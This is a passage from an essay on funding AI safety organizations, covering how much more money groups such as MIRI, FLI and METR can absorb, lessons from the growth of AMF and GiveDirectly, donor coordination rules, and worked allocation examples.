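The plan for staff looks achievable. MIRI spent $4.5 million on salaries, benefits and payroll taxes in 2025 and planned to spend $5.4 million on people in 2026. That 19% increase is within the 10–30% that Gleave thought most AI safety organizations could manage, though MIRI's staff costs had fallen by 7% the year before. The communications team had about seven full-time people, and the appeal described three more positions: someone to follow AI developments, someone to measure which arguments work, and someone to maintain relationships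 with allies. A grantmaker would still need to ask how many people MIRI employs in total and who would supervise the new staff.

The larger budget is harder to believe. The extra $2 million a year would pay for eight more people at $250,000 each. If staff costs grew by 30% in both 2026 and 2027, MIRI would spend about $2.8 million more on people over the two years than if they stayed at $5.4 million. The other $1.2 million of the extra $4 million would have to go to advertising, contractors or other things that need few new staff.

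Suppose a grantmaker judges that every dollar does at least 2 units of good in the median plan, between 1 and 2 in faster hiring, and less than 1 in the remaining $1.2 million. These values are invented. MIRI might also expect about $1 million a year in gifts without an appeal, roughly what it received from 2022 to 2024. The table covers 2026 and 2027 together.

| | Bar of 2 | Bar of 1 |
|---|---|---|
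| Spending that meets the bar | $16 million | $18.8 million |
| Reserves | $10 million | $10 million |
| Room for more funding | $6 million | $8.8 million |
| Gifts expected without an appeal | $2 million | $2 million |
| Funding gap | $4 million | $6.8 million |

The grantmaker's opinion of MIRI's strategy matters more than any of this arithmetic. A funder who thinks an international halt is unattainable may judge even the median plan to be below its funding bar, in which case MIRI has no room for more funding by that funder's standard.

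The appeal raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The total of $16.3 million is nearly twice the room for more funding shown in the table at the lower bar. Together with the $10 million in reserves, it would pay for more than three years of spending at $8 million a year.

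A donor in late 2026 should therefore not rely on the targets from December 2025. MIRI says the new money lets it hire more confidently and carry out ambitious plans, and it has since launched AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. Before giving more, a donor would need to know what MIRI would do with a budget well above $10 million a year, which MIRI did not describe in its appeal.

### Grants for one project and results nobody can count

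Many grants fund one team or project, and it can be hard to tell what they change. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI's Integrity Team to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The tests were for a consortium working with the European Union's AI Office, which was due to gain enforcement powers that August. If FAR.AI would have paid for the same tests from its other funding, the grant freed $500,000 for something else. If the tests would otherwise have come too late for August, the grant may have achieved what Founders Pledge intended. A funder could find out by asking FAR.AI for the team's budget with and without the grant, then comparing both with what the team later spends.

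Results are also much harder to check in research than in delivering health supplies. VillageReach could report how many health centres had run out of a vaccine, though even its figures were unreliable, because two sets for the same province did not match and a chart for one province was a copy of another's. One reader commenting on MIRI's appeal on the EA Forum asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The reader understood that MIRI had kept most of its work private for fear that publishing it would be dangerous, and suggested that it could at least describe the type of each secret project and the hours spent on it.

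MIRI's recent work is more public, but its value is still hard to measure. MIRI's book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with its authors drew millions of views. But MIRI wants governments to act, and it said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. For the next grant, a funder could agree with MIRI on a few results to check after a year, such as whether it has filled the three communications posts and whether any legislator has used its draft proposals. The funder could also record in advance how likely it thinks each result is, then check later whether its forecasts were too optimistic.

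## Testing the plans against organizations that grew fast

A grantmaker's best check on a growth plan is what the organization, and others like it, did the last time they received a lot of money. MIRI's appeal and VillageReach's scenarios were forecasts by organizations that wanted the money. A record of past growth is harder to exaggerate, and it includes unplanned delays from problems such as a partner pulling out or a senior post staying empty for a year. The record can also mislead, since a group that has never had much money may never have had the chance to grow.

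The simplest check compares a group's planned annual spending with the most it has ever spent in a year. A group that has never spent more than $2 million in a year and plans to spend $8 million is claiming that it can quadruple its spending. Few AI safety groups have tried that, so some of the best-documented cases come from global health and poverty.

### The Against Malaria Foundation's unspent millions

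When GiveWell ranked the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) first in late 2011, AMF's largest distribution was 270,000 bed nets in Malawi. Over the next two years, donors gave it $10.6 million because of GiveWell's recommendation, but it managed only one further distribution, which cost about $1 million. By November 2013 it held enough money for about 4 million nets, roughly 15 times the earlier 270,000. GiveWell stopped recommending AMF until it had committed most of the money.

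GiveWell's *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)* attributes much of the trouble to the increase in scale. AMF had run its small distributions with nonprofit partners, but to place 4 million nets it had to negotiate with national malaria programmes. Those programmes could turn to much larger funders, some of which could pay for a whole country's nets. AMF also asked for detailed public data on whether people received and used the nets, and preferred to pay only for the nets while others covered shipping and monitoring. A deal in Sierra Leone fell through in September 2013. GiveWell could not tell which of these obstacles mattered most.

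AMF disagreed that it had no room for more funding. It said that people who needed nets were easy to find, and that it could have distributed every net it could afford if it had accepted high rates of theft. That is a good defence of AMF's caution, but it also supports GiveWell's decision, because AMF had not yet found enough distributions that met its own standard. Giving What We Can, another charity recommender, kept AMF on its list in *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013), but said that it and GiveWell disagreed less than it might appear.

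GiveWell also thought that a much larger sum, $30 million to $40 million, might have helped, because AMF could have paid for an entire country's distribution and become a more attractive partner. A few million more would only have given it more deals to find. AMF's marginal returns may therefore have fallen and then risen again, and a grantmaker who looked only at the next million would have missed the later rise.

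AMF finalized the first large agreement in 2014, for 676,000 nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo at a cost of about $2 million, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation finalizes distribution agreement for ~676,000 nets*. The distribution was 2.5 times the size of the one in 2011. By December AMF had committed $8.4 million to distributions and had $6.8 million left, and GiveWell restored its recommendation.

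AMF had a list of possible distributions worth $36 million. In GiveWell's *Our updated top charities* (2014), the target for new donations is much lower because it depends on what AMF had already done. The calculation amounts to this:

growth multiple = (money in hand + new money) / money committed in the past year

With $10 million in new money, the multiple is 16.8 / 8.4, or 2. With $25 million it is about 3.8. GiveWell thought a multiple between two and four would let AMF do much more than before without raising serious doubts about whether it could cope. It chose the lower end, $10 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was giving $5 million of that, which left $5 million for other donors.

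GiveWell had no study to support the range of two to four, but it decided in advance what would change its mind. It expected AMF to commit most of its money within 24 months. If AMF made little progress in the first 12 months, GiveWell would consider lowering the target or suspending the recommendation again.

GiveDirectly's chief executive estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) now spends roughly $100 million to $150 million a year. GiveWell had good reason to stop sending it money in 2013, but AMF's two years of unspent donations did not mean it could never grow.

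### GiveDirectly in 2020

GiveDirectly, whose cash transfers GiveWell used as its unit of value, grew much faster than AMF. Its chief executive says it grew from $40 million a year to about $250 million in 2020, when it responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. GiveDirectly's audited *Financial Statements* (2021) show a slightly smaller increase, and also show which parts of the organization grew.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
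|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 44.6 | 229.4 | +414% |
| Pandemic payments in the United States | 0 | 147.1 | New |
| International work | 40.7 | 76.2 | +87% |
| Personnel, all programmes | 6.4 | 11.6 | +81% |

Most of the growth came from a programme that needed few new staff. GiveDirectly sent $1,000 payments to poor American households through Propel, an app that more than 2 million people were already using to manage their food stamps, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Matter of Trust*. The accounts assign only about $250,000 of personnel costs to the American programme, or $1 for every $580 it gave away. Abroad, where staff have to find and enrol households village by village, personnel costs were $1 for every $9 given away. Some of the work on the American payments is probably counted under management costs, but that can explain only a small part of the difference.

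The growth in international work is a better comparison for an AI safety group that has to hire people. That work grew 87% in a year, which is still very fast, and personnel costs rose almost as quickly.

GiveDirectly had prepared for some of its growth. In late 2014, it had spent or committed about $15 million over the previous year and believed it could handle up to $40 million, which GiveWell considered reasonable. GiveDirectly (2019) claimed an annual capacity of more than $100 million, over twice what it was spending. It reported delivering more than $165 million in 2021, including $1,000 payments to 47,000 American households. That leaves about $118 million for people in other countries, so the 2019 claim was roughly right, though it wasn't tested until two years later, during the pandemic.

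But the chief executive has since written that the expansion nearly broke GiveDirectly. Many staff burned out. The organization took operational risks he would not take again, and in several places it avoided catastrophe only through luck. None of this would be obvious from the accounts, which show a clean audit opinion and a sixfold increase in the money given to recipients. A grantmaker checking a group's record should talk to people who worked there during the fastest growth, including some who left.

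He also describes an earlier failure in Uganda, where GiveDirectly had neglected to build relationships with officials and rumours spread that it was buying votes. The government shut down the programme, and GiveDirectly took two years to recover. More money would not have shortened the delay. An AI safety group that relies on one government agency's cooperation could face a similar delay after a change of minister.

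### The Future of Life Institute after Buterin's gift

The largest sudden gift to an AI safety group went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI and other threats to humanity and makes grants to others. FLI spent less than $500,000 in 2020 and reported no salaries. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it a huge amount of SHIB, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. According to an account carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, he expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for it because so few buyers were trading SHIB. FLI ended up raising about $500 million from the gift.

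Other published figures for the gift are higher. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* gives $665.8 million, and Bordelon's (2024) *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* gives a similar amount. Most of the difference is a loss FLI took when it sold assets. The tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show $670.5 million in contributions for 2021 and a $123.6 million loss on asset sales. FLI ended the year with $537 million, enough for 33 years at its 2021 rate of spending.

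| Year | Total spending ($ million) | Grants to other organizations | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16.1 | 13.4 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| 2025 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 19.5 |

The 2021 grant figures come from Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*. The 2022 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, and the later ones from its *Audited Financial Statements* and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

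FLI spent $379 million in 2022, but that total may overstate how much it found a use for, because at least half of the year's grants seem to have gone to two organizations that shared its leadership. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists grants of $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation (which is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure) and $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both to 2025, but 2022 is much more likely. The Lightcone Foundation's 2022 return, summarized by Siviq, shows income of $163.3 million, and Cause IQ records the $25 million as income of the Future of Life Foundation in the same year.

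The Lightcone Foundation spent only $10 million in 2022 and had $147.7 million at the end of the year, so most of that money had moved from one reserve to another. In 2025 the foundation gave $45.2 million to FLI, about 99% of FLI's income. FLI itself ended that year with net assets of $4.3 million, or about five weeks of spending, which would alarm a reader who didn't know about the related foundation. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment that gives the institute long-term stability.

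FLI's own capacity grew much more slowly than its wealth. Bordelon reported that it had only about two dozen employees by March 2024, nearly three years after the gift. Its non-grant spending rose by 42% in 2024 and 92% in 2025. In 2025, payroll rose by 41%, from $3.6 million to $5 million, while spending on marketing and communications tripled to $5.8 million. Grants rose even faster, from $7.3 million to $26.7 million. FLI managed to spend much more in 2025 mainly by giving money to other groups and buying publicity.

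The accounts don't show whether this money was well spent, because they don't record whether the advertising changed anyone's mind or what the recipients did with their grants. If those recipients were themselves short of mentors, FLI's grants would have moved the problem to them.

Buterin attached no conditions, so FLI at least had no deadline for spending the money. By waiting, it lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, but spending faster would have meant finding good uses for half a billion dollars with almost no staff.

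### Money that arrived without growth

MIRI also received an unusually large amount of funding in 2021, just as it was scaling back its research. The money supported it through several years without a fundraiser and through a move into communications and policy, but it would have been a mistake to expect the money to produce a larger research programme.

MIRI's growth looks much more encouraging over the last three years than over the last five. Its spending grew by an average of 13% a year from 2022 to 2025, but in 2025 it was still about the same as in 2020. The $16.3 million MIRI raised after its 2025 appeal will be a harder test of its ability to grow, because it now has to hire for the teams it wants to expand.

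Redwood Research expanded early and then contracted, and had ten people in the September 2025 count. It may have shrunk because it hired faster than it could supervise, or because it found a research direction that needed fewer people. The second would be no reason to refuse it money. A funder considering another expansion should ask Redwood's leaders, and some of the people who left, why it shrank.

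### Comparing growth with the 10–30% estimate

The table compares Gleave's range of 10–30% a year with how fast several organizations grew. For periods of several years, the rate is the constant yearly growth that would produce the same total change.

| Organization | What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMF | Money committed or spent | 2014–2026 | 23–27% |
| GiveDirectly | Money committed or spent | 2014–2019 | 24% |
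| GiveDirectly | Personnel costs | 2019–2020 | 81% |
| FLI | Payroll | 2023–2025 | 39% |
| FLI | Spending other than grants | 2023–2025 | 65% |
| MIRI | Spending | 2022–2025 | 13% |
| Pivotal fellowship | Places | 2024–2025 | 153% |

AMF and GiveDirectly both grew by about 25% a year over long periods. At that rate, a $4 million budget becomes $12 million in five years and $37 million in ten, so an organization can change a lot without ever growing very fast. Their growth doesn't confirm Gleave's estimate, since neither charity trains researchers and both often had to wait for donations.

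The faster growth rates lasted only briefly or came from organizations that started small. A group of six that hires six people grows by 100% but may need only one more supervisor. Apollo Research started in 2023 and had 19 people in the September 2025 count. If it began with ten people, it grew by more than 30% a year but added only nine people in total, or about one for each person it started with. For groups this small, the number of newcomers per experienced colleague is more informative than the percentage.

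A funder could test METR's plans for growth against its accounts. In 2024 METR took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, so its spending would have to grow by 66% to match that income. At 30% a year, the top of Gleave's range, this would take two years, with spending of $10.7 million in 2025 and $13.9 million in 2026. If METR had proposed a budget of $13.6 million for 2025, a funder could have asked why it expected to grow that much in one year. There might be a good answer, such as large spending on contractors or compute, which need less mentoring than new researchers do.

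An organization's growth rate depends on the measure used as well as the period. FLI's audited payroll rose by 38% in 2024, well above Gleave's range, but the salaries in its tax returns rose by only 11%, at the bottom of that range. The audited figure may include benefits and payroll taxes that the tax return lists separately. Neither figure measures headcount. Four of FLI's directors who appear in the returns for both 2023 and 2024 received about $199,000 more in total in 2024, either because they got raises or because some had joined partway through 2023. A grantmaker should ask for the number of full-time staff on the same date each year, along with how many joined and how many left.

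The organizations that grew fastest relied heavily on people they had not trained. GiveDirectly used an app that another company had built, and FLI paid for advertising and the work of its grantees. Fellowships such as Pivotal and MATS rely on mentors, many of whom have jobs elsewhere. AMF stalled for two years because it could not find partners for large distributions. It grew once it had them. If a plan calls for growth far above 30%, the grantmaker should find out which outsiders the group plans to rely on and whether they have agreed.

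That pattern comes from a handful of cases, which are well known because something unusual happened to them. A group that doubled its staff, achieved little and closed may have left no public record. There are also no controls, so nobody knows how FLI would have developed with a tenth of the money, or whether AMF would have signed the same agreements in 2014 with less money in the bank. Donors also tend to offer large sums to organizations that already look ready for them. The cases can disprove a claim that no organization can grow by 80% in a year, but a grantmaker can't use them to estimate how likely the next one is to succeed.

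### Whether the work stays as good

An organization can spend its new money on schedule while each dollar achieves less than before. The economist John List calls this a voltage drop. His book *The Voltage Effect* (2022) reports that between 50% and 90% of programmes lose a substantial part of their measured effect when they expand. He says this can happen because the first result was luck, the first participants were unusually likely to benefit, costs rise with size, or the expansion has side effects that a small trial could not reveal. Some programmes also owe their success to particular people, as a restaurant may depend more on its chef than on its ingredients.

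Researchers tested that last possibility in a national experiment in Kenya, randomly assigning the same programme of contract teachers to be run by either a nonprofit or the government. Pupils' test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations where the nonprofit ran it, a solid improvement for a school programme, but the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero where the government ran it. The experiment changed the programme's management as well as its scale, so it is better evidence about handing a programme over than about a single organization hiring more people.

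List's 50–90% range is the share of programmes that weaken, not the size of each one's loss, so it would be wrong to cut every AI safety group's expected results by that much. Most AI safety groups also have no measured effect to start from. The statistical part of his argument still applies to these groups. If a grantmaker expands a group because it has just had an exceptional year, part of that success was probably luck, and the next year is likely to look worse even if the expansion goes well.

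Reliance on particular people is probably a larger concern in research. If one founder chose every successful project when the group had eight people, the group's record is mostly evidence about that founder's judgement. At 25 people, somebody else will have to choose some of the projects. The grantmaker can ask which of the group's best results came from projects the founder did not choose or closely direct. If none did, a plan to triple the staff depends on other people choosing and directing projects well, which the group has not yet shown they can do.

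The available measures of quality in fast-growing AI safety groups are weak. The only evidence that Pivotal's weakest fellow was as good after the programme more than doubled is a commenter's guess. MATS's figure for how many participants went on to work in AI safety covers only those from before 2025, and its summer 2026 cohort is too recent for a comparison. Even when that cohort's figures arrive, they will depend partly on how many jobs are available. GiveWell was better able to judge AMF and GiveDirectly because both went back to check on the people they had served. In 2014 it judged that GiveDirectly had kept its quality high while growing, though it thought the pace of growth might have led to a case of staff fraud.

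A research group could check whether the quality of its work changed as it grew by asking outside researchers to rate a mix of its projects from before and after an expansion, with names and dates removed. Some reviewers would recognize the work, and a newer project may look less important only because others have not yet built on it. The review would also take time from experienced researchers, who are scarce. But for a group that wants several million dollars to double in size, a few days of reviewers' time would cost very little compared with the grant.

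## Deciding how much to give, when and in what form

A grantmaker can use a group's plans and record to estimate how much more money the group could spend well. How much any one funder should give also depends on other funders. If a second funder was about to fill the group's funding gap, the first funder's gift does only as much good as whatever the second funder supports instead. That may be excellent work, or the second funder may hold the money until next year.

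### Sharing a gap with other donors

In 2015, GiveWell considered this problem from the perspective of a large funder, the foundation Good Ventures. Good Ventures could have filled the whole funding gap of every charity GiveWell recommended, but GiveWell also expected individuals to give those charities tens of millions of dollars. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three rules the foundation could follow. The table applies them to a hypothetical charity with a $10 million funding gap, to which individuals would give $3 million.

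| Rule | Foundation gives | Gap left | What an individual's extra $1,000 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging: wait, then fill whatever remains | $7 million | None | Nothing |
| Matching: give $1 for each $1 from individuals | $3 million | $4 million | $2,000 |
| Splitting: commit to half the gap in advance | $5 million | $2 million | $1,000 |

Funging gets the charity all the money it can use, but individuals who understand the rule have no reason to give. Matching gives them a strong reason, but their choices then determine how much the foundation gives and to whom. GiveWell chose splitting as a compromise.

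GiveWell advised Good Ventures to give the larger of two amounts: the $24.9 million needed to fully fund the most valuable opportunities, or half the cost of everything GiveWell would have been happy to offer to individuals. It included the first amount because it cared more about funding those opportunities than about other donors' incentives. The 50% share was larger, at about $44.4 million. GiveWell did not base that share on a forecast of what individuals would give, because that would have been another form of funging. It dropped the rule in 2016, when Good Ventures began setting a budget for these charities that didn't depend on the size of their funding gaps.

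According to notes from Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali had not heard of splitting before GiveWell described it to him, but he thought it a defensible way to coordinate with donors too numerous to talk to. Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, objected that the case for splitting holds only if one is very pessimistic about donors' ability to cooperate. That objection has more force in AI safety, where a few funders provide most of the money and can talk directly. GiveWell itself thought two large donors could often agree on a fair division this way.

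Splitting also protects individuals less than the table implies if the gap lasts more than a year. Suppose the foundation is the invented charity's only other donor, and it would pay $5 million this year and half of the remaining $5 million next year. If an individual gives $1 million this year, only $4 million remains, and the foundation pays $2 million next year instead of $2.5 million, so half of the individual's gift has replaced foundation money. After three recalculations like this, the charity has only $125,000 more than it would have had without the $1 million.

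In practice, some unfunded plans lapse before anyone pays for them. Let *d* be the share of the unfunded gap that lapses each year, and *s* the share of an individual's gift that the foundation never replaces. A gift of $1 saves *d* from lapsing. Of the rest, the foundation would have paid half the next year anyway, and the other half faces the same prospects again:

*s* = *d* + ½(1 − *d*)*s*, so *s* = 2*d* / (1 + *d*)

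An individual's $100 adds about $18 in the long run if 10% of unfunded plans lapse each year, and about $67 if half do. Plans in AI safety probably lapse quickly, because candidates take other jobs and experiments go out of date as models improve, so this kind of funging reduces a small donor's impact less there. A large funder can avoid it by paying half of each year's new needs, without counting unmet needs from earlier years.

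### Why a good group may still be short of money

The largest funder may rate a group highly and still leave it with a funding gap. In May 2026 the writer Scott Alexander named five groups, including METR, Apollo and MATS, that he thought could absorb an extra $10 million, and asked how such gaps could exist when Coefficient Giving had so much money. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, replied in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) with four reasons why this can happen.

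The group may want a wider range of funders, and money from donors other than Coefficient Giving is scarcer. In that case, another donor's gift is worth more than the work it pays for, because it also makes the group less vulnerable if its main funder changes its mind.

The extra work may do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for funding. A donor with a lower bar can reasonably pay for it, but one with the same bar should do so only if they have a reason to rate the work more highly than Coefficient Giving does.

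A group may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months. A donor who already knows the group can check for new uses much faster than one who doesn't.

Or the group may be waiting for Coefficient Giving to renew or expand its grant because nobody there has time to review the request. A gift then mainly gets money to the group sooner. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Coefficient Giving would give the group $1 million nine months from now, and that it would drop the grant if somebody else paid first. A donor who gives $1 million today lets the work start nine months sooner but adds only $200,000, on average, to the group's eventual funding. That can still be a very good gift if the work would be much less useful in nine months.

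Muehlhauser added that some apparent funding gaps are out of date, because a group may have won a large grant that outsiders haven't heard about. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five groups, most of them within the past year. Old appeals can also make a group look more desperate than it is. FutureSearch, which publishes machine-generated forecasts of what AI safety groups would achieve with different amounts of money, found that the research group Apart was still running in summer 2026 with about four staff, although its proposal had warned that its funding would run out in mid-2025.

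A donor should therefore ask the group which of these reasons applies and, with its permission, ask Coefficient Giving too. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving share this information with the Survival and Flourishing Fund for each applicant. Knowing that work had fallen below the funding bar would be particularly useful, since an outsider could easily mistake the resulting gap for one nobody had looked at.

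### When a group refuses money

How much more funding METR can accept depends on who offers it. A donation from someone at a company whose models it tests could influence its findings or make people doubt them. An earlier, undated appeal in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* said that METR would take money from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half its funding. By March 2026, METR said it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality and usually applied tighter limits than its formal policy required, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* The rule is now stricter, and METR's *Why donate?* states that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

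Suppose METR could use another $5 million at the funding bar. Donors whose money it can accept will give $3 million, and employees of AI companies, whose money it doesn't accept, would give $4 million. Its funding gap is still $2 million. The employees can help fill it only indirectly, by giving to groups that do accept their money, so that other funders have more left for METR.

Many other groups would take money from AI companies or their employees. Transformer reported that Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from those companies' employees. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from both the companies and their employees. A grantmaker who expects large gifts from AI company employees should therefore subtract them from FAR.AI's funding gap but not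 from METR's.

Someone replying to METR's appeal had advised individual donors to give elsewhere, because METR's support from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, suggested that it could raise money from people who would otherwise spend it less well. This was reasonable, and METR now lists many other supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. But the stricter rule has since excluded a group of rich and interested donors. METR also competes with the same companies for staff, and it said in the appeal that their rapidly rising pay made recruitment depend partly on fundraising.

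METR uses large amounts of free access to AI companies' models, which limits its independence. If a company withdrew that access, METR would have to buy it or do less work, so a funder might set aside some money for that case.

### Dividing $6 million among three groups

In a hypothetical example, a grantmaker has $6 million for three groups, after allowing for what everyone else will give. The first dollar to group A does 3 units of good, and the marginal value of funding falls by 1 unit for every $1 million the group receives. Group B's marginal value starts at 2 units but falls by only 0.25 per $1 million. Group C can use $2 million for a project that does 1.5 units of good per dollar, and can't use more.

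If the next dollar would do more good at A than the last dollar does at B, the grantmaker should move money from B to A. The best division is therefore the one at which no such move would help. Let *a* and *b* be the grants to A and B in millions of dollars. If C gets its full $2 million, $4 million is left, and A and B should have equal marginal values:

3 − *a* = 2 − 0.25*b*, with *a* + *b* = 4

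This gives *a* = 1.6 and *b* = 2.4. The last dollar to each does 1.4 units of good, slightly less than a dollar does at C, so giving C its full $2 million was right.

| Group | Grant | Total good done | Value of the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.6 million | 3.52 | 1.4 |
| B | $2.4 million | 4.08 | 1.4 |
| C | $2 million | 3 | 1.5 |
| All three | $6 million | 10.6 | |

A grantmaker who gave everything to A because its first dollar does the most good would get only 4.5 units, since A can't usefully spend more than $3 million. Giving everything to B would produce 7.5 units. An even split of $2 million each would produce 10.5, almost as much as the best division.

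Exact grant sizes matter little in this example, as long as all the groups are worth funding. If the grantmaker added a fourth group that achieved nothing and gave each of the four $1.5 million, the total would fall to 8.3. The grantmaker's time is probably better spent finding out whether a group deserves any money than working out whether A should get $1.6 million or $2 million.

Another funder's plans can change the division a lot. If that funder gives A $1 million first, A's next dollar is worth 2 instead of 3. The grantmaker should then give A only $800,000 and raise B's grant to $3.2 million.

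Being wrong about C's limit would also reduce output substantially. If C can use only $1 million, the division in the table produces 9.1 units, while the best division would produce 10.4. The grantmaker could promise C the full $2 million but pay the second half only after C has committed the first. If C stalls before then, the other $1 million can still go to A and B.

### Choosing the form of a grant

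Unrestricted money for several years is the most useful kind to a well-run group, because the group can offer candidates secure jobs and drop a project that is going badly without asking the funder. Large funders often combine it with grants for particular work. Coefficient Giving, for example, has given Epoch AI general support, and in March 2026 gave it $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centres. GiveWell (2022) considered using flexible grants to help strong organizations keep going and work out how they could expand later, in preparation for years when GiveWell might have much more money than usual.

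The disadvantage of a long commitment is that the funder may later come to think less of the group. GiveWell often expected to make an "exit grant" when it stopped supporting an organization, to give the organization time to adjust, and it counted the possible cost when choosing the size of the original grant. If a funder plans to give $2 million and thinks there is a 25% chance that it will later make a $1 million exit grant, the expected cost is $2.25 million.

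A funder who doubts a hiring plan can pay in instalments as people join. For a group short of supervisors, it makes sense to pay for a research manager now and for four junior posts once the manager has started. The funder should commit the later money in writing, because the group can't honestly offer anyone a job if the funder has only promised to consider paying for it. Paying for each hire, however, gives the group a reason to hire somebody mediocre. Making the later money depend only on hiring the manager reduces that temptation, since a bad manager would make the following hires harder.

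Instalments tied to results are harder to design. Many of FutureSearch's forecasts estimate how likely governments or AI companies are to cite a group's new work in official documents. These estimates stayed low at every level of funding, mainly because official bodies rarely credit outside groups, even when they use those groups' work. A funder who released money only after such a citation might withhold it from a group that was doing well.

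A group short of managers may need a grant to hire one before it can use money to hire anyone else. Coefficient Giving's own AI team has the same problem. Muehlhauser has hired several people straight from university who were soon directing a lot of money, but he said the team could take only a limited number of such hires before it needed more experienced managers.

Training programmes take longer to produce results, and most of the benefit goes to the organizations that later employ the trainees. The funder should base the size of the grant on how many mentors are available and how many jobs trainees are likely to find. People who already have suitable jobs can be trained without needing new ones. For example, the AI Leadership Collective, a new organization that Catalyze Impact helped to start, runs fellowships for employees of AI companies who want to carry out safety projects where they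 work.

### Paying for new organizations

If existing groups can't grow quickly, a funder can also pay people to start new ones. One of Apollo Research's founders argued for this in 2023, during one of Apollo's early hiring rounds. The applicants to Apollo alone seemed strong enough to staff a handful of new groups. The founder guessed that the field had between two and twenty capable people for every available place. The low figure was for people who could do useful work within a month, and the high one was for those who might need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

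The founder's argument for new organizations also depended on how fast AI safety had to grow. A handful of existing organizations might manage tenfold growth in about four years, but tenfold growth every two years would probably require more of them. Even the slower pace is 78% a year, far above the 10–30% that Gleave thought organizations could sustain while training people properly. At 30% a year, tenfold growth takes almost nine years. So if Gleave is right about existing organizations, the case for new ones is stronger than the founder claimed.

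On this view, a failed group would do little harm, because many of its members would otherwise be working outside the field, and they could join another group. The founder proposed grants of $100,000 to $300,000 a person for teams of up to five to try working together for about a year. The teams could start without an original research plan, by repeating or extending other people's work. Not every team would need a senior mentor, because fairly junior researchers with management experience or good judgement could already guide others.

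That last claim matters most, and the founder had little evidence for it. If it is wrong, a new group needs an experienced researcher, who will often come from an existing group. The field then has the same number of mentors and one more organization to run. Small groups also duplicate overhead. Five groups of four people, each with its own head of operations at $200,000, would spend $1 million on those posts, while a single group of 20 might need only one. The $800,000 difference would pay for three researchers at $250,000 each. New groups can share some of these services or buy them from specialists, but they still need somebody to raise money, recruit and deal with the board.

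Incubators have since provided good evidence that people will start organizations. One winter cohort at Catalyze Impact produced 11, including Wiser Human, whose two founders had experience in risk management and software engineering, and Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks. This doesn't show how many of the new organizations will do valuable work.

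The experience of one start-up whose founder came through MATS and Catalyze suggests that the losses from failure are larger than assumed in the 2023 argument. The founder spent much of the first half of 2025 on demonstrations and grant applications, and won no grants. An investor then put in $125,000. The founder parted from one co-founder in October and from a second in January, and wound the company down in 2026. The founder, a trained researcher, had spent more than a year on it, although they presumably learned a good deal about running an organization.

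Most such founders may not be short of money. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley with more than 25 organizations in its building, is taking three to six founding teams for six months from January 2027. It gives them desks, advice and help with hiring, but no funding, and it expects most to have money already. Constellation says new groups have more trouble finding the right people and honest feedback than money. It offers help with both, so its opinion isn't neutral, but the start-up's two separations are consistent with it. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field drives would-be founders away by giving people who build organizations less status than researchers and writers. Its author runs an AI safety organization and admits the conflict of interest and the thin evidence.

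Muehlhauser's team at Coefficient Giving now decides what the field is missing, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies or more specialized auditors, then recruits a founder to build it. He said much of the team's success had come from people outside its usual networks, so founders are scarce partly because searching for them takes a lot of staff time. A commenter with experience at an incubator doubted that the approach works well in general, because a vision is hard to pass on and people talented enough to carry it out are often already doing something as good. A search therefore makes most sense when the missing project is clearly better than what the likely founders are doing now.

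Some recent organizations have started large, with experienced people. According to FutureSearch, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small alignment group, founded Resolution, which absorbed Timaeus and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The merger avoids duplicate overheads and gives newcomers more senior colleagues, but the growth plan is very ambitious compared with most groups' past growth. A funder could reasonably pay for the founding team straight away, and for each later round of hiring once the previous hires have settled in.

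### Giving now or waiting

A grantmaker can divide money between years in the same way as between groups, by moving it to wherever the next dollar does more good. Suppose the best remaining use of a dollar today does *v* units of good, and a dollar next year would do *w* units if the work still comes in time. If savings earn a return of *r* and there is a probability *p* that the work comes too late, waiting is better when

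(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)*w* > *v*

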